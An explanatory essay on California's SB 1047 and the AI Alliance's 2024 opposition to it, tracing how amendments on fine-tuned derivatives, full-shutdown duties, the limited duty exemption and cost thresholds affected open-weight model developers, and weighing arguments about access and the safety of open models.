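# The AI Alliance's 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047

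## SB 1047, the AI Alliance and the letter of May 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and research bodies that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, announced its opposition in May, around the time the bill cleared the state Senate. The Alliance's main complaint concerned open-weight models, whose trained numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Most people in the 2024 debate called such models "open source". The Alliance argued that developers of these models could not meet the bill's demands because they lose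 control of a model once other people have copies.

### The bill and its backers

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the organisations that formally back it are its sponsors. Wiener had three sponsors, and they did not all want the same thing from the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading researchers and company heads, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Encode Justice is a youth organisation. Economic Security California Action was concerned about market power. Its director, Teri Olle, said that a handful of corporations dominated AI, and she welcomed the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Alliance would soon raise a similar concern about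 concentration to argue against the bill.

Olle's remarks appear in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the press release in which Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the bill. The office described the bill as a set of basic precautions, such as safety testing and cybersecurity, against a few very grave dangers, including novel biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. The bill would impose duties only on "the handful of extremely large AI developers", not on startups. Wiener's office also promised an advisory council to support open-source AI, so from the start Wiener was presenting himself as a supporter of the open-source developers who would later oppose him.

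Most AI bills that year dealt with particular uses of AI, such as hiring decisions or deepfakes. In *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, MultiState counted some 600 state AI bills and identified SB 1047 as the clearest example of regulating the model itself and the company that trains it. The difference between the two approaches is modest for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because it also controls how people use the model, but larger for a company that gives its model away and has no such control.

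### What the bill required in May 2024

The legislature amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the dates in LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, so any claim about what it required needs a date. The $100 million minimum computing cost that people now associate with SB 1047 was not added until 5 June. The same amendments changed the test for the bill's main exemption to require "reasonable assurance", a standard that the May text already applied to developers' safety protocols. The 5 June print, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), shows both the old and new wording, so it preserves the text the Alliance objected to.

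The duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". In May, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, or if its developer had used enough computing power to expect performance on common benchmarks at least equal to that of a model trained above that line in 2024. The second test accounted for improvements in training methods. A developer in 2027 might match the 2024 standard with far less computing, and the May text would still have covered its model, however little the training cost. Wiener's office had estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost over $100 million, but the May definition had no cost threshold. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing used to train any model that existed in June 2024.

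Before training a covered model, a developer could try to escape most of the duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption". (The March text called this a "positive safety determination"; the amended text of 16 April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows the change of name.) To claim it, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, with a margin for safety and an allowance for changes that anyone might make to the model after training. A hazardous capability meant that the model could make any of these much easier to bring about:

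- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal in a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable gravity.

A capability counted even if it emerged only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. The most practical way for a developer to qualify was to show that the planned model would perform worse than, and be no more capable than, an existing model that plainly lacked such capabilities.

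A developer claiming the exemption had to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury, which alarmed some founders. Chris Lengerich of the startup Context Fund told Bloomberg Law, for *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), that perjury suits statements about the past, whereas here a developer would be swearing to a forecast about a general-purpose technology. He had a point about the exemption, but developers did not have to claim it. In the version that the Senate passed on 21 May, they "may" make the determination, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A developer with doubts could forgo the exemption and take on the full duties, which included certifying each year, also under penalty of perjury, that it had complied.

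Those full duties began before training. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety and security protocol that described its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. It also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", the bill's term for stopping a covered model and specified copies of it. Critics called this a "kill switch", a phrase that California Senate Judiciary Committee staff also used in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), their analysis of the March text. The developer could not start training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model to cause a "critical harm", meaning one of the disasters listed above. After training, the developer had to test the model's capabilities. If it still could not claim the exemption, it had to put reasonable safeguards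 in place before release, and withhold the model if the risk was still unreasonable. Some of these duties also applied to the model's derivatives, which the bill defined to include modified and unmodified copies.

The state attorney general would have enforced the bill. According to the Judiciary Committee's staff, civil penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of the weights, but only after actual harm or if there was an imminent threat to public safety. Ari Kagan, an AI consultant working with Wiener, called this "extremely light-touch enforcement" at a town hall on 30 May, arguing that the attorney general's office had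 the capacity to pursue only the most important cases. He may well have been right that the state would bring few cases, but a company's lawyers would still have had to go by the duties as written when deciding whether to approve a release.

### Open weights and fine-tuning

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay from the research company Answer.AI, distinguishes between two ways a company can let the public use a model, deployment and release. Deployment means running a system that uses the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, while release means handing over the weights and code. When a company only deploys a model, every request passes through its servers, so it can watch for misuse, close an account, fix a fault for all users at once, or shut the model down. After a release, it can do none of this to the copies on other people's machines. The law firm Fenwick observed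 in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024) that a model's weights are nearly impossible to retract once released, and that users can get around a model's built-in guardrails.

In exchange, startups and academics can build on a model they could never have afforded to train, and outside experts can examine how it works. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately.

Much of that building takes the form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour. The Assembly committee's staff used a rough comparison to illustrate how cheap this is. Leaked specifications, which the staff warned might not be entirely reliable, suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). OpenAI had told its customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples,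 or around 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that amount. A model would have to change much more than this to help build a weapon, and the comparison does not show how much fine-tuning that would take. But it shows that a stranger with a small budget can alter a model that was very expensive to make, which is why the bill's references to later modifications mattered so much to anyone who released weights.

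### Who the AI Alliance spoke for

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with, by its own count, more than 50 founding members and collaborators. They included chip and hardware companies (AMD, Intel, Dell, Cerebras) and AI firms that publish or host models, such as Hugging Face and Stability AI. The Cleveland Clinic, the physics laboratory CERN, the Linux Foundation and many universities also joined, among them Berkeley, Cornell, Yale and the University of Tokyo. The Alliance also listed two US government agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation. It now describes itself as a non-profit foundation that supports open AI projects.

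The two founders, Meta and IBM, had commercial reasons to want open models to flourish. Understanding AI asked, in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, why Meta was giving away models that had cost it millions of dollars to train. In a July 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that giving models away costs Meta little revenue because it doesn't rely on selling access to them, and that an open standard protects it from depending on a rival's closed system. IBM sells software and consulting to other businesses and owns Red Hat, an open-source software company, so good free models give it more to build on and sell services around.

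However, the bill would have affected them differently from the other members. Meta could plausibly have developed a covered open-weight model, and the bill's duties would then have applied to it directly. A hospital or university department was never going to spend $100 million on one training run, so it stood to lose only if Meta or a similar company stopped releasing weights.

Members of the Alliance did not have to share a view of SB 1047. Hugging Face, a founding member, submitted its own comments on the bill with EleutherAI and Mozilla (2024), neither of them a founding member. Berkeley was a member, yet Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The co-founders of Answer.AI, a far smaller organization than the Alliance, also disagreed about the bill. Eric Ries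 endorsed it in Wiener's first press release, while Jeremy Howard became one of its best-known opponents.

### The statement itself

The Alliance called its text "A statement in opposition to California SB 1047". Its web page *Our members are building the future of AI* lists the text under "Advocacy", as "our perspectives and recommendations". Bloomberg Law described it on 7 June as an open letter, and it is still often called that, though strictly it was a public statement in the Alliance's own name and not a letter to particular legislators. The Alliance later wrote that it had "publicly raised concerns" in May 2024.

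On 8 May, a group of trade associations wrote a joint letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee opposing the 30 April version of the bill (Software and Information Industry Association [SIIA], 2024). It was a more conventional piece of lobbying than the Alliance's letter. The two letters made overlapping complaints, and both used the phrase "technically infeasible", but the trade associations relied more on the argument that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

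The exact date of the Alliance's statement is unclear, so it may have addressed either the 30 April or the 16 May version of the bill. The difference hardly matters for the size threshold or the exemption. The test of 10^26 operations or similar performance was in the bill in March and still there in mid-May, and the requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability survived until June. It is less clear whether the statement came before or after the Senate vote. The Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 5 votes to 0 on 16 May, and the full Senate passed it by 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Alliance was therefore trying either to stop a bill that was about to pass the Senate easily or to influence the Assembly, which took it up next.

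The Alliance argued that developers have little or no control over what happens to a model after others download it, yet the bill would hold them partly responsible for whatever those others make from it. It concluded that the bill penalised openness and that some of its requirements were technically impossible for an open developer to meet. As a result, it predicted slower innovation, less access to the most advanced AI, weaker progress on safety and security, and damage to California's economy. The Alliance described these effects as "directly contradicting the bill's stated purpose", in a passage that the trade group Chamber of Progress reproduced in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The bill's opening findings give this charge some support, because they gave the state two tasks, to avoid the most severe risks of AI and to keep innovation and computing power within reach of academics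 and startups as well as large companies.

To show what openness had already achieved, the Alliance pointed to its members' work. IBM and NASA had together released models for analysing satellite data. StarCoder, an open model that writes computer code, came out of a project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, another founding member. Meta had released Llama 3 in April, and users had already downloaded it more than a million times, according to Bloomberg Law. These are good examples of what people do with open models, but they are poor evidence about SB 1047 because all three were far below the bill's threshold. Meta trained the larger version of Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly one sixteenth of the amount that would have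 made it a covered model. The other two were much smaller still. The examples count against the bill only if one also predicts that its duties would have led Meta to withhold the weights of its later, larger models.

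## Responsibility for a model after its release

The AI Alliance's central complaint was that the bill contained "technically infeasible requirements", as quoted by the Chamber of Progress. This complaint rests on the fact that a company cannot take back weights it has published. A closed developer can correct its mistakes after launch, but an open developer has to get everything right before release, including its forecast of what others will do to the model afterwards. The same legal duty is therefore much heavier for an open developer.

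A law can penalise openness in this way without mentioning it. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* conceded that the bill did not expressly prohibit open technology, but argued that it "requires the impossible from open-source developers". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

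No open developer, however careful, could switch off a copy of its model on a stranger's computer, so "infeasible" is the right word for a duty to do so. The word doesn't fit a rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, because any developer can obey that rule by keeping the weights, though it may lose a lot by doing so. The May text contained both the duty and the rule. Legislators later fixed the problem with the duty and deliberately kept the rule.

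### Derivatives and the fine-tuning limit

The bill placed most duties on the developer of the original model rather than on whoever made a derivative of it. The version that Wiener introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), counted copies of a model and combinations of it with other software as derivatives, and the only exception was for an "entirely independently trained" model. The mid-May text kept that definition, so fine-tuning, however extensive, could not turn a derivative into a new model with its own responsible developer.

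SIIA and other trade associations objected in their letter of 8 May that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". They wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. That principle works for ordinary fraud, but less well for the bill's critical harms. A civil penalty is unlikely to deter someone who wants to cause mass casualties, and few people could pay for $500 million of damage.

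The missing limit was also bad for safety, because a company could have spent a billion dollars further training someone else's model without taking on any of an original developer's duties. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill against most of its critics, lists this among the bill's real problems.

Bloomberg Law reported on 7 June that Wiener had promised new language to free open-source developers from liability for models that others had substantially fine-tuned. The legislature had already printed that language on 5 June. That version of the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), no longer counted a model as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computation used to train the original. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the change in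 *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, under the heading "The Big Fix".

Suppose a company trains a model with 2×10^26 operations, twice the bill's size threshold, and releases the weights, and a second firm then fine-tunes it. Under the 5 June text, the original developer's responsibility ended once the second firm had used more than 5×10^25 operations. It is less clear whether the second firm then became responsible, because the text did not specify whether the firm should add the original developer's operations to its own. If they were added, the total was more than 2.5×10^26 and the fine-tuned model was a covered model. If they were not, a firm that had used only slightly more than 5×10^25 operations was below the threshold, and nobody would have owed the bill's duties for the fine-tuned model.

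With a percentage limit, the second firm also had to know how much computation the original developer had used, so the 5 June text required developers who allowed fine-tuning to supply enough information to work it out. Amendments later in June solved both problems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, sets out the committee's amendments, which fix the limit at 3×10^25 operations and treat a covered model fine-tuned with at least that much as a new covered model. In the example, the limit fell from 25 percent of the original computation to 15 percent. The change helped developers of larger models even more, since the fixed limit was only 3 percent of the original computation for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

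Under the enrolled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), a second firm that fine-tuned a model became the responsible developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Many people remember only the $10 million condition, and Brookings summarises the rule that way. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as Wiener's office had roughly estimated, then 3×10^25 cost about $30 million, and the $10 million condition would have made no difference until computing prices fell by two-thirds. A firm that spent $15 million before then, at the estimated price, would have used only half the necessary computation and would not have become the responsible developer.

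The table shows how each version applies to the example and to a second firm that spends about $40 million fine-tuning the model with 4×10^25 operations.

| Version | When responsibility passes to the second firm | Limit in the example | Responsible after 4×10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Never | None | Original developer |
| 5 June | Above 25 percent of the original computation | 5×10^25 | Original developer |
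| Privacy committee, June | At 3×10^25 operations | 3×10^25 | Second firm |
| Final bill, August | At 3×10^25 operations, if they cost over $10 million | 3×10^25 | Second firm |

The cost condition protected small firms that fine-tune models, but it did not help the original developer, because an extra condition could only make it harder for responsibility to pass to someone else. It also made the definition of a derivative confusing. Read literally, the final text included a copy fine-tuned with 3×10^25 operations or fewer only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly every existing fine-tuned copy. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and a court might have read the cost as part of the description of the computing limit.

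All of these limits were far above the amount of fine-tuning that can change how a model behaves, as the committee's staff admitted. They wrote that the original developer would be guaranteeing the model's safety against fine-tuning with up to nearly a third of the computation of a model at the size threshold, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." By their GPT-4 comparison, behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning with about one 65-millionth of the computation used in the original training. In the example, that would be about 3×10^18 operations, or one ten-millionth of the 3×10^25 limit.

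A small change in behaviour from fine-tuning can let people use a model to build weapons without adding a new ability, if the model already has that ability and only a safeguard blocks it. Brookings reports that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

The committee proposed letting the Frontier Model Division, the regulator the bill would create, adjust the limit from 2027. It is hard to see what number would have worked. If the limit had been low enough for the original developer to vouch for every modification below it, a hobbyist who spent a few dollars modifying a $200 million model would have become its responsible developer. The original developer could also have escaped its duties as soon as anyone made a trivial change.

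### Full shutdown

The mid-May text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every machine "within the custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill's definition of a person included any individual, company or association. Read literally, this required a developer to be able to stop copies on anyone's computer, which is impossible once the weights are public. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, so "a person" may have meant only the developer or operator doing the shutting down, but the definition did not include that limit.

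Brookings says that versions of the bill before late June "had unambiguously required developer control of the model", but the May wording does not match that description. Open developers who complained in May that the bill demanded the impossible were reading this provision correctly.

Wiener promised that the shutdown requirement would not apply to open-source models, and the 5 June text largely kept that promise. It replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a standard licence open to anyone, meaning one that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor negotiated separately. Without this exclusion, the developer might still have needed a way to stop the many copies of open models that users run on machines rented in someone else's cluster. The California Chamber of Commerce, which the committee's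 staff quoted, found the exclusion needlessly hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

The privacy committee dropped the licence test and simplified the definition of a full shutdown, which now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The staff concluded that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control. They added that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware used to train or run the model, so that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

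Their wording did not quite secure this, because "a covered model" had no such qualification. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, argued after the June change that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. Brookings, which usually corrected the bill's critics, called this case "more ambiguous". Li's argument had a good answer, since unmodified copies counted as derivatives and a downloaded copy therefore fell under the item limited to models controlled by a developer. But a developer's lawyers would not have wanted to depend on that reading. The final bill settled the question by adding "controlled by a developer" to the covered model item as well. It also required developers to consider, before a shutdown, whether stopping the model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

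Legislators responded similarly to a related complaint about incident reports. The trade associations had argued in May that the duty to report safety incidents was incompatible with open source because it would require developers to monitor all downstream uses. The 5 June text required reports about derivatives only if the derivatives were in the developer's custody, control or possession. The 72-hour deadline ran from when the developer learned of an incident, so the developer of an open model did not have to search for incidents on other people's machines.

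### A judgement before training

The limited duty exemption raised a different problem because it concerned a model that did not exist yet. In February, the bill required every developer of a covered model to decide before training whether its model qualified. The spring amendments made that decision optional. The trade associations called this "a distinction without a difference", because the definition was the same and a developer that could not meet it still faced the full duties. They were right about the substance, but a developer in doubt no longer had to make a formal finding.

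The California Chamber of Commerce saw a "perpetual catch-22" in the bill because a developer could learn what a model was capable of only by training and testing it, but in the Chamber's reading could not train it before determining whether it qualified for the exemption. The 5 June text in fact allowed a developer to train a model under the full duties, test the finished model, and then have a second chance to claim the exemption. But the full duties forbade a developer to start training if an unreasonable risk remained, so it still had to make some forecast before training.

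That forecast was harder for an open developer, which had to account for changes that outside experts might make to bring out a dangerous ability, and could not correct copies it had already released. The bill protected a developer that mistakenly claimed the exemption in good faith, as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. But a developer that had already published the weights could stop only its own copies. To be sure of this protection, it would have had to hold back the weights for a month.

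Wiener responded to the fear of prosecution by saying that wrong predictions about a model and good-faith mistakes are not perjury. Brookings, which quotes him, notes that a perjury conviction in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it is false. This answers the worry that someone could go to prison for an honest forecast, but not the worry about how confident a developer had to be.

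Amendments on 5 June replaced the bill's May standard with "reasonable assurance" and specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings uses that wording to rebut critics who claimed that developers had to prove or guarantee safety, including Caltech researchers who called the task virtually impossible. The rebuttal works against people who wrote after 5 June but is weaker against the Alliance, whose letter predates that wording. Even the May version, however, included "reasonably" and did not demand a guarantee.

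Another provision in the 5 June text helps the supporters' case. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing body, had identified it by the time of release. So a developer that overlooked a danger nobody else had found could have kept its exemption.

The privacy committee then abolished the exemption. Its staff agreed that asking developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing. They also thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as risky. The industry's complaint led to a stricter bill, in which every developer of a covered model had to plan for its risks before training and assess them before release. The staff also feared that the old requirement to "refrain" from releasing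 a model that posed an unreasonable risk might mean only that developers had to try not to release it. The new text prohibited the release, and applied to risks from derivatives as well as from the model itself.

### Reasonable precautions or a guarantee

Supporters maintained throughout that the bill asked for precautions, not a guarantee. The committee's staff described the bill's requirements as basic risk assessments, broadly in line with what the companies already claimed to do. In an open letter to the AI community, Wiener called open sourcing "a critical driver of innovation and security in the software world" and insisted the bill did nothing to stifle it.

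On 8 August, Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to him together with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models. They were friendlier than the Alliance, praising the planned public computing cluster, accepting that developers share responsibility for safety, and asking for changes. But they still expected the bill to harm open-source developers directly. They argued that "reasonable assurance" remained open-ended because the bill explained only what the term did not mean.

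Their letter compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak because a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, whereas the bill was about models that could make a mass-casualty attack possible. A more precise objection concerned the safety protocol, where a developer had to specify tests and results that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives. An open developer would be setting a pass mark for models that other people had not made yet. As a sensible precaution, it could hire experts to attack its own model with fine-tuning and see what capabilities they could bring out. But such a test covers only the methods the experts think of, and the developer cannot recall the model once it is released.

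The final text partly addressed this objection. It required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law that, as Brookings points out, has hundreds of years of precedent. The protocol had to describe a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risks, but no longer had to specify which results would be sufficient. The bill banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "will" cause or materially enable a critical harm, where the June version had "can". It also excluded harms unless the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled them, and it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

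Opponents continued to object to the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies wrote on 23 August that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. In a statement as the bill went to the governor, Mozilla acknowledged many positive changes but still expected serious harm to open source. Its example was that the state had power over the computing thresholds but no legal duty to update them as AI proved safe. The AI Alliance said its concerns from May "remain", and listed burdens on open-source development, slower innovation and reduced access for startups. It did not repeat its claim that the requirements were technically infeasible. The best example of an infeasible requirement had been the shutdown duty, which by then applied only to models under a developer's control.

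Every amended version of the bill kept the developer's duty to consider what others might do with the weights. Brookings accepts that the bill would make open release harder when a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, but adds that existing negligence law may already impose a similar standard. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards for a few dollars, a careful developer must judge the model roughly as if it had none. To defend releasing a covered model, the developer would have needed evidence that the model gave little help with a catastrophic attack even with its safeguards removed.

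## Access to AI and the safety of open models

A developer without such evidence could have complied with SB 1047 by keeping its weights private. The AI Alliance's wider case was about who would lose out if developers did this. In its later call for a veto, it warned that the bill would "increase reliance on proprietary systems". The Alliance also predicted weaker progress on safety, assuming that open models are safer because many people can inspect them.

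### From legal risk to lost access

The access argument holds even if the bill covers no start-ups. Start-ups use open-weight models because few of them can afford to train their own. If legal risk leads the few companies that can afford it to stop publishing weights, everyone who builds on those weights loses too.

Understanding AI described this chain of events in July 2024, using Meta as its example. Meta had just released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, less than two-fifths of the bill's threshold. The next generation could easily have exceeded it. Meta would then have had to give reasonable assurance even about copies whose safeguards other people had removed. Some readings of the bill exposed Meta to millions of dollars in liability, so cautious lawyers would have advised against release. Start-ups would then have faced a market with strong proprietary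 models and much weaker open ones.

In a letter quoted by CalChamber (2024), Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote that most of the discoveries behind modern AI came from open source and open science. She said the bill could damage American competitiveness, especially in California. Faculty and students from several University of California campuses signed a separate statement opposing the bill.

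Understanding AI quoted Zvi Mowshowitz's blunt reply that if the bill stopped a release, that was a sign the release should have been stopped. That is true of a dangerous model, but the access argument is about models that are safe enough to release but whose safety is hard to guarantee, or whose benefits outweigh their risks. A model that helps someone attack a power grid may help many more people defend one, and Understanding AI doubted that Meta could count on a court to take this into account. The final bill's "reasonable care" standard would have improved Meta's chances, because negligence law ordinarily weighs a risk against the burden of avoiding it, including the benefits people would lose.

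The weakest step in the argument is how much legal risk the bill would have added. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, pointed out that California law already required developers to take reasonable care, and that people harmed by a model could already sue. Meta was releasing models under that law. A first penalty of $10 million on a $100 million model would hardly have deterred a company of its size. Brookings notes that after the August amendments, the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The remaining risk was mostly that a company would have to defend a release in court after a catastrophe, with its own safety protocol as evidence. That might still have stopped a release, but it is a smaller change than "legal risk" suggests.

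### Which companies the bill covered

Many opponents claimed that the bill would regulate start-ups directly. Brookings calls this potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of SB 1047. Its examples include Fei-Fei Li's warning that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every use of their models, and a claim by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. Both claims were wrong about the final bill, which applied to small developers only if they spent very large sums on computing.

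The claim was stronger in May, because the bill then set no minimum training cost and its performance test could eventually have covered a start-up's cheaply trained model. Wiener wrote on 20 May that critics had raised "good faith concerns" about smaller developers and academic researchers, and that he was exploring changes.

The $100 million threshold, added in June, dealt with this problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed that only the legislature could change the figure, so a regulator could not gradually extend the bill to smaller companies. The threshold would also have exempted stronger models as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could train a model with 2×10^26 operations for the same money, without any duties under the bill. According to Understanding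 AI, this might make the law ineffective if laboratories learned to train leading models for less than $100 million.

The threshold protected start-ups from direct regulation and let open developers release a growing range of models freely. It did not help start-ups that needed one of the most expensive models, which they could least afford to replace.

Supporters of the bill saw an advantage in regulating only the largest developers. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2024) argued that safety standards for the "foundation models" on which start-ups build would reduce risk across the industry without burdening small companies. Like the Alliance's argument, this assumes that small companies depend on models from large developers. If Meta tests a model, fixes the problems it finds and publishes the weights, thousands of small companies get a safer model for free, but they don't get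 the model at all if Meta decides that publishing it is too risky.

### CalCompute and Lessig's circuit breakers

Wiener's bill included CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant for start-ups and academics. Under the June version, the state's Department of Technology would hire consultants to plan it. The consultants would survey existing cloud services, estimate costs and work out how to choose which projects to support. The department could accept private donations and grants alongside state money.

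In the R Street Institute's letter *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, opponents complained that CalCompute, the planned computing cluster, had shrunk to "a mere feasibility study" and might never exist.

Even if CalCompute had been completed, it could not have replaced open weights. Computing time lets a university run, examine and fine-tune a model, but the university needs a model to start with, and training one above the bill's threshold would have taken $100 million of computing time. CalCompute would have been most useful to researchers who already had good open models. The June version of the bill also required companies selling access to covered models to publish uniform prices. That might have made access to proprietary models fairer, but customers still could not have modified the models freely or run them privately.

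Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024) that the bill would encourage people to build on open models. Critics had said that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off. Lessig compared the shutdown requirement to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers, which does not deter anyone from making electrical products. He wrote that a company that builds on an unreasonably dangerous model may itself be liable for the harm, so it should prefer a model that someone can stop.

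In the same article, however, Lessig reassured open developers that the shutdown duty applied only to models under their control. A start-up running a downloaded copy would therefore have had no circuit breaker supplied by the developer, which weakens his argument. The argument does apply to start-ups that use an open model through the developer's servers, but they would have much the same protection with a closed model.

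Lessig's point about liability applies better to the bill's other duties. Developers would have had to publish a redacted safety protocol and, later, undergo outside audits. A hospital or bank choosing between two open models might well have preferred the audited one.

### Inspection, and what it cannot fix

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement from July 2026, makes the safety argument for openness most fully. The first version, from NVIDIA, had 25 signatories, including the Alliance's founders, IBM and Meta. The later list has more than 200 companies and organisations, including OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models are closed.

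The signatories argue that being closed does not alone make a model safe. Thieves can steal closed models, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If a country relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and they give people defending computer systems access to tools as capable as the attackers'. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had told Wiener much the same in August 2024, calling open source one of the clearest pathways to reducing risk.

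Much of this is right. With the weights, a researcher can study a model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later, even if the company no longer offers the model. But the comparison with open-source software fails when a flaw needs fixing. When someone finds a vulnerability in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it. A model's developer can publish a safer version too, but an attacker will keep the old one. Inspection can therefore reveal a dangerous flaw without removing it from the copies attackers keep. It also can't protect safeguards that anyone can strip out for a few dollars.

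Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill. Bengio (2024) described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source who did not see it as "an end in itself".

The 2026 statement concedes much of this, including that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers can't control them after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In 2024, the Alliance had cited the same loss of control as a reason not to hold developers responsible for what others did. The signatories still oppose a ban and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That principle is reasonable for products that a regulator can take off the market after the first accidents, but it is a poor one for mass-casualty weapons and irrevocable releases, because the weights will already have been widely copied by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm.

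Researchers have been looking for safeguards that survive release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material, with no loss of unrelated abilities. This is encouraging, and 300 million tokens is 1,500 times the amount at which OpenAI told customers to expect a change in behaviour. But by the usual rule of thumb, training on that many tokens takes only about 10^19 operations, less than a two-millionth of the limit below which SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned model. The models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in a prompt.

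A developer can also attack its own model before release. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported that the fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. OpenAI thus produced something close to the evidence a careful open developer would have needed under the bill, though this was easier because gpt-oss was not the strongest model available at the time.

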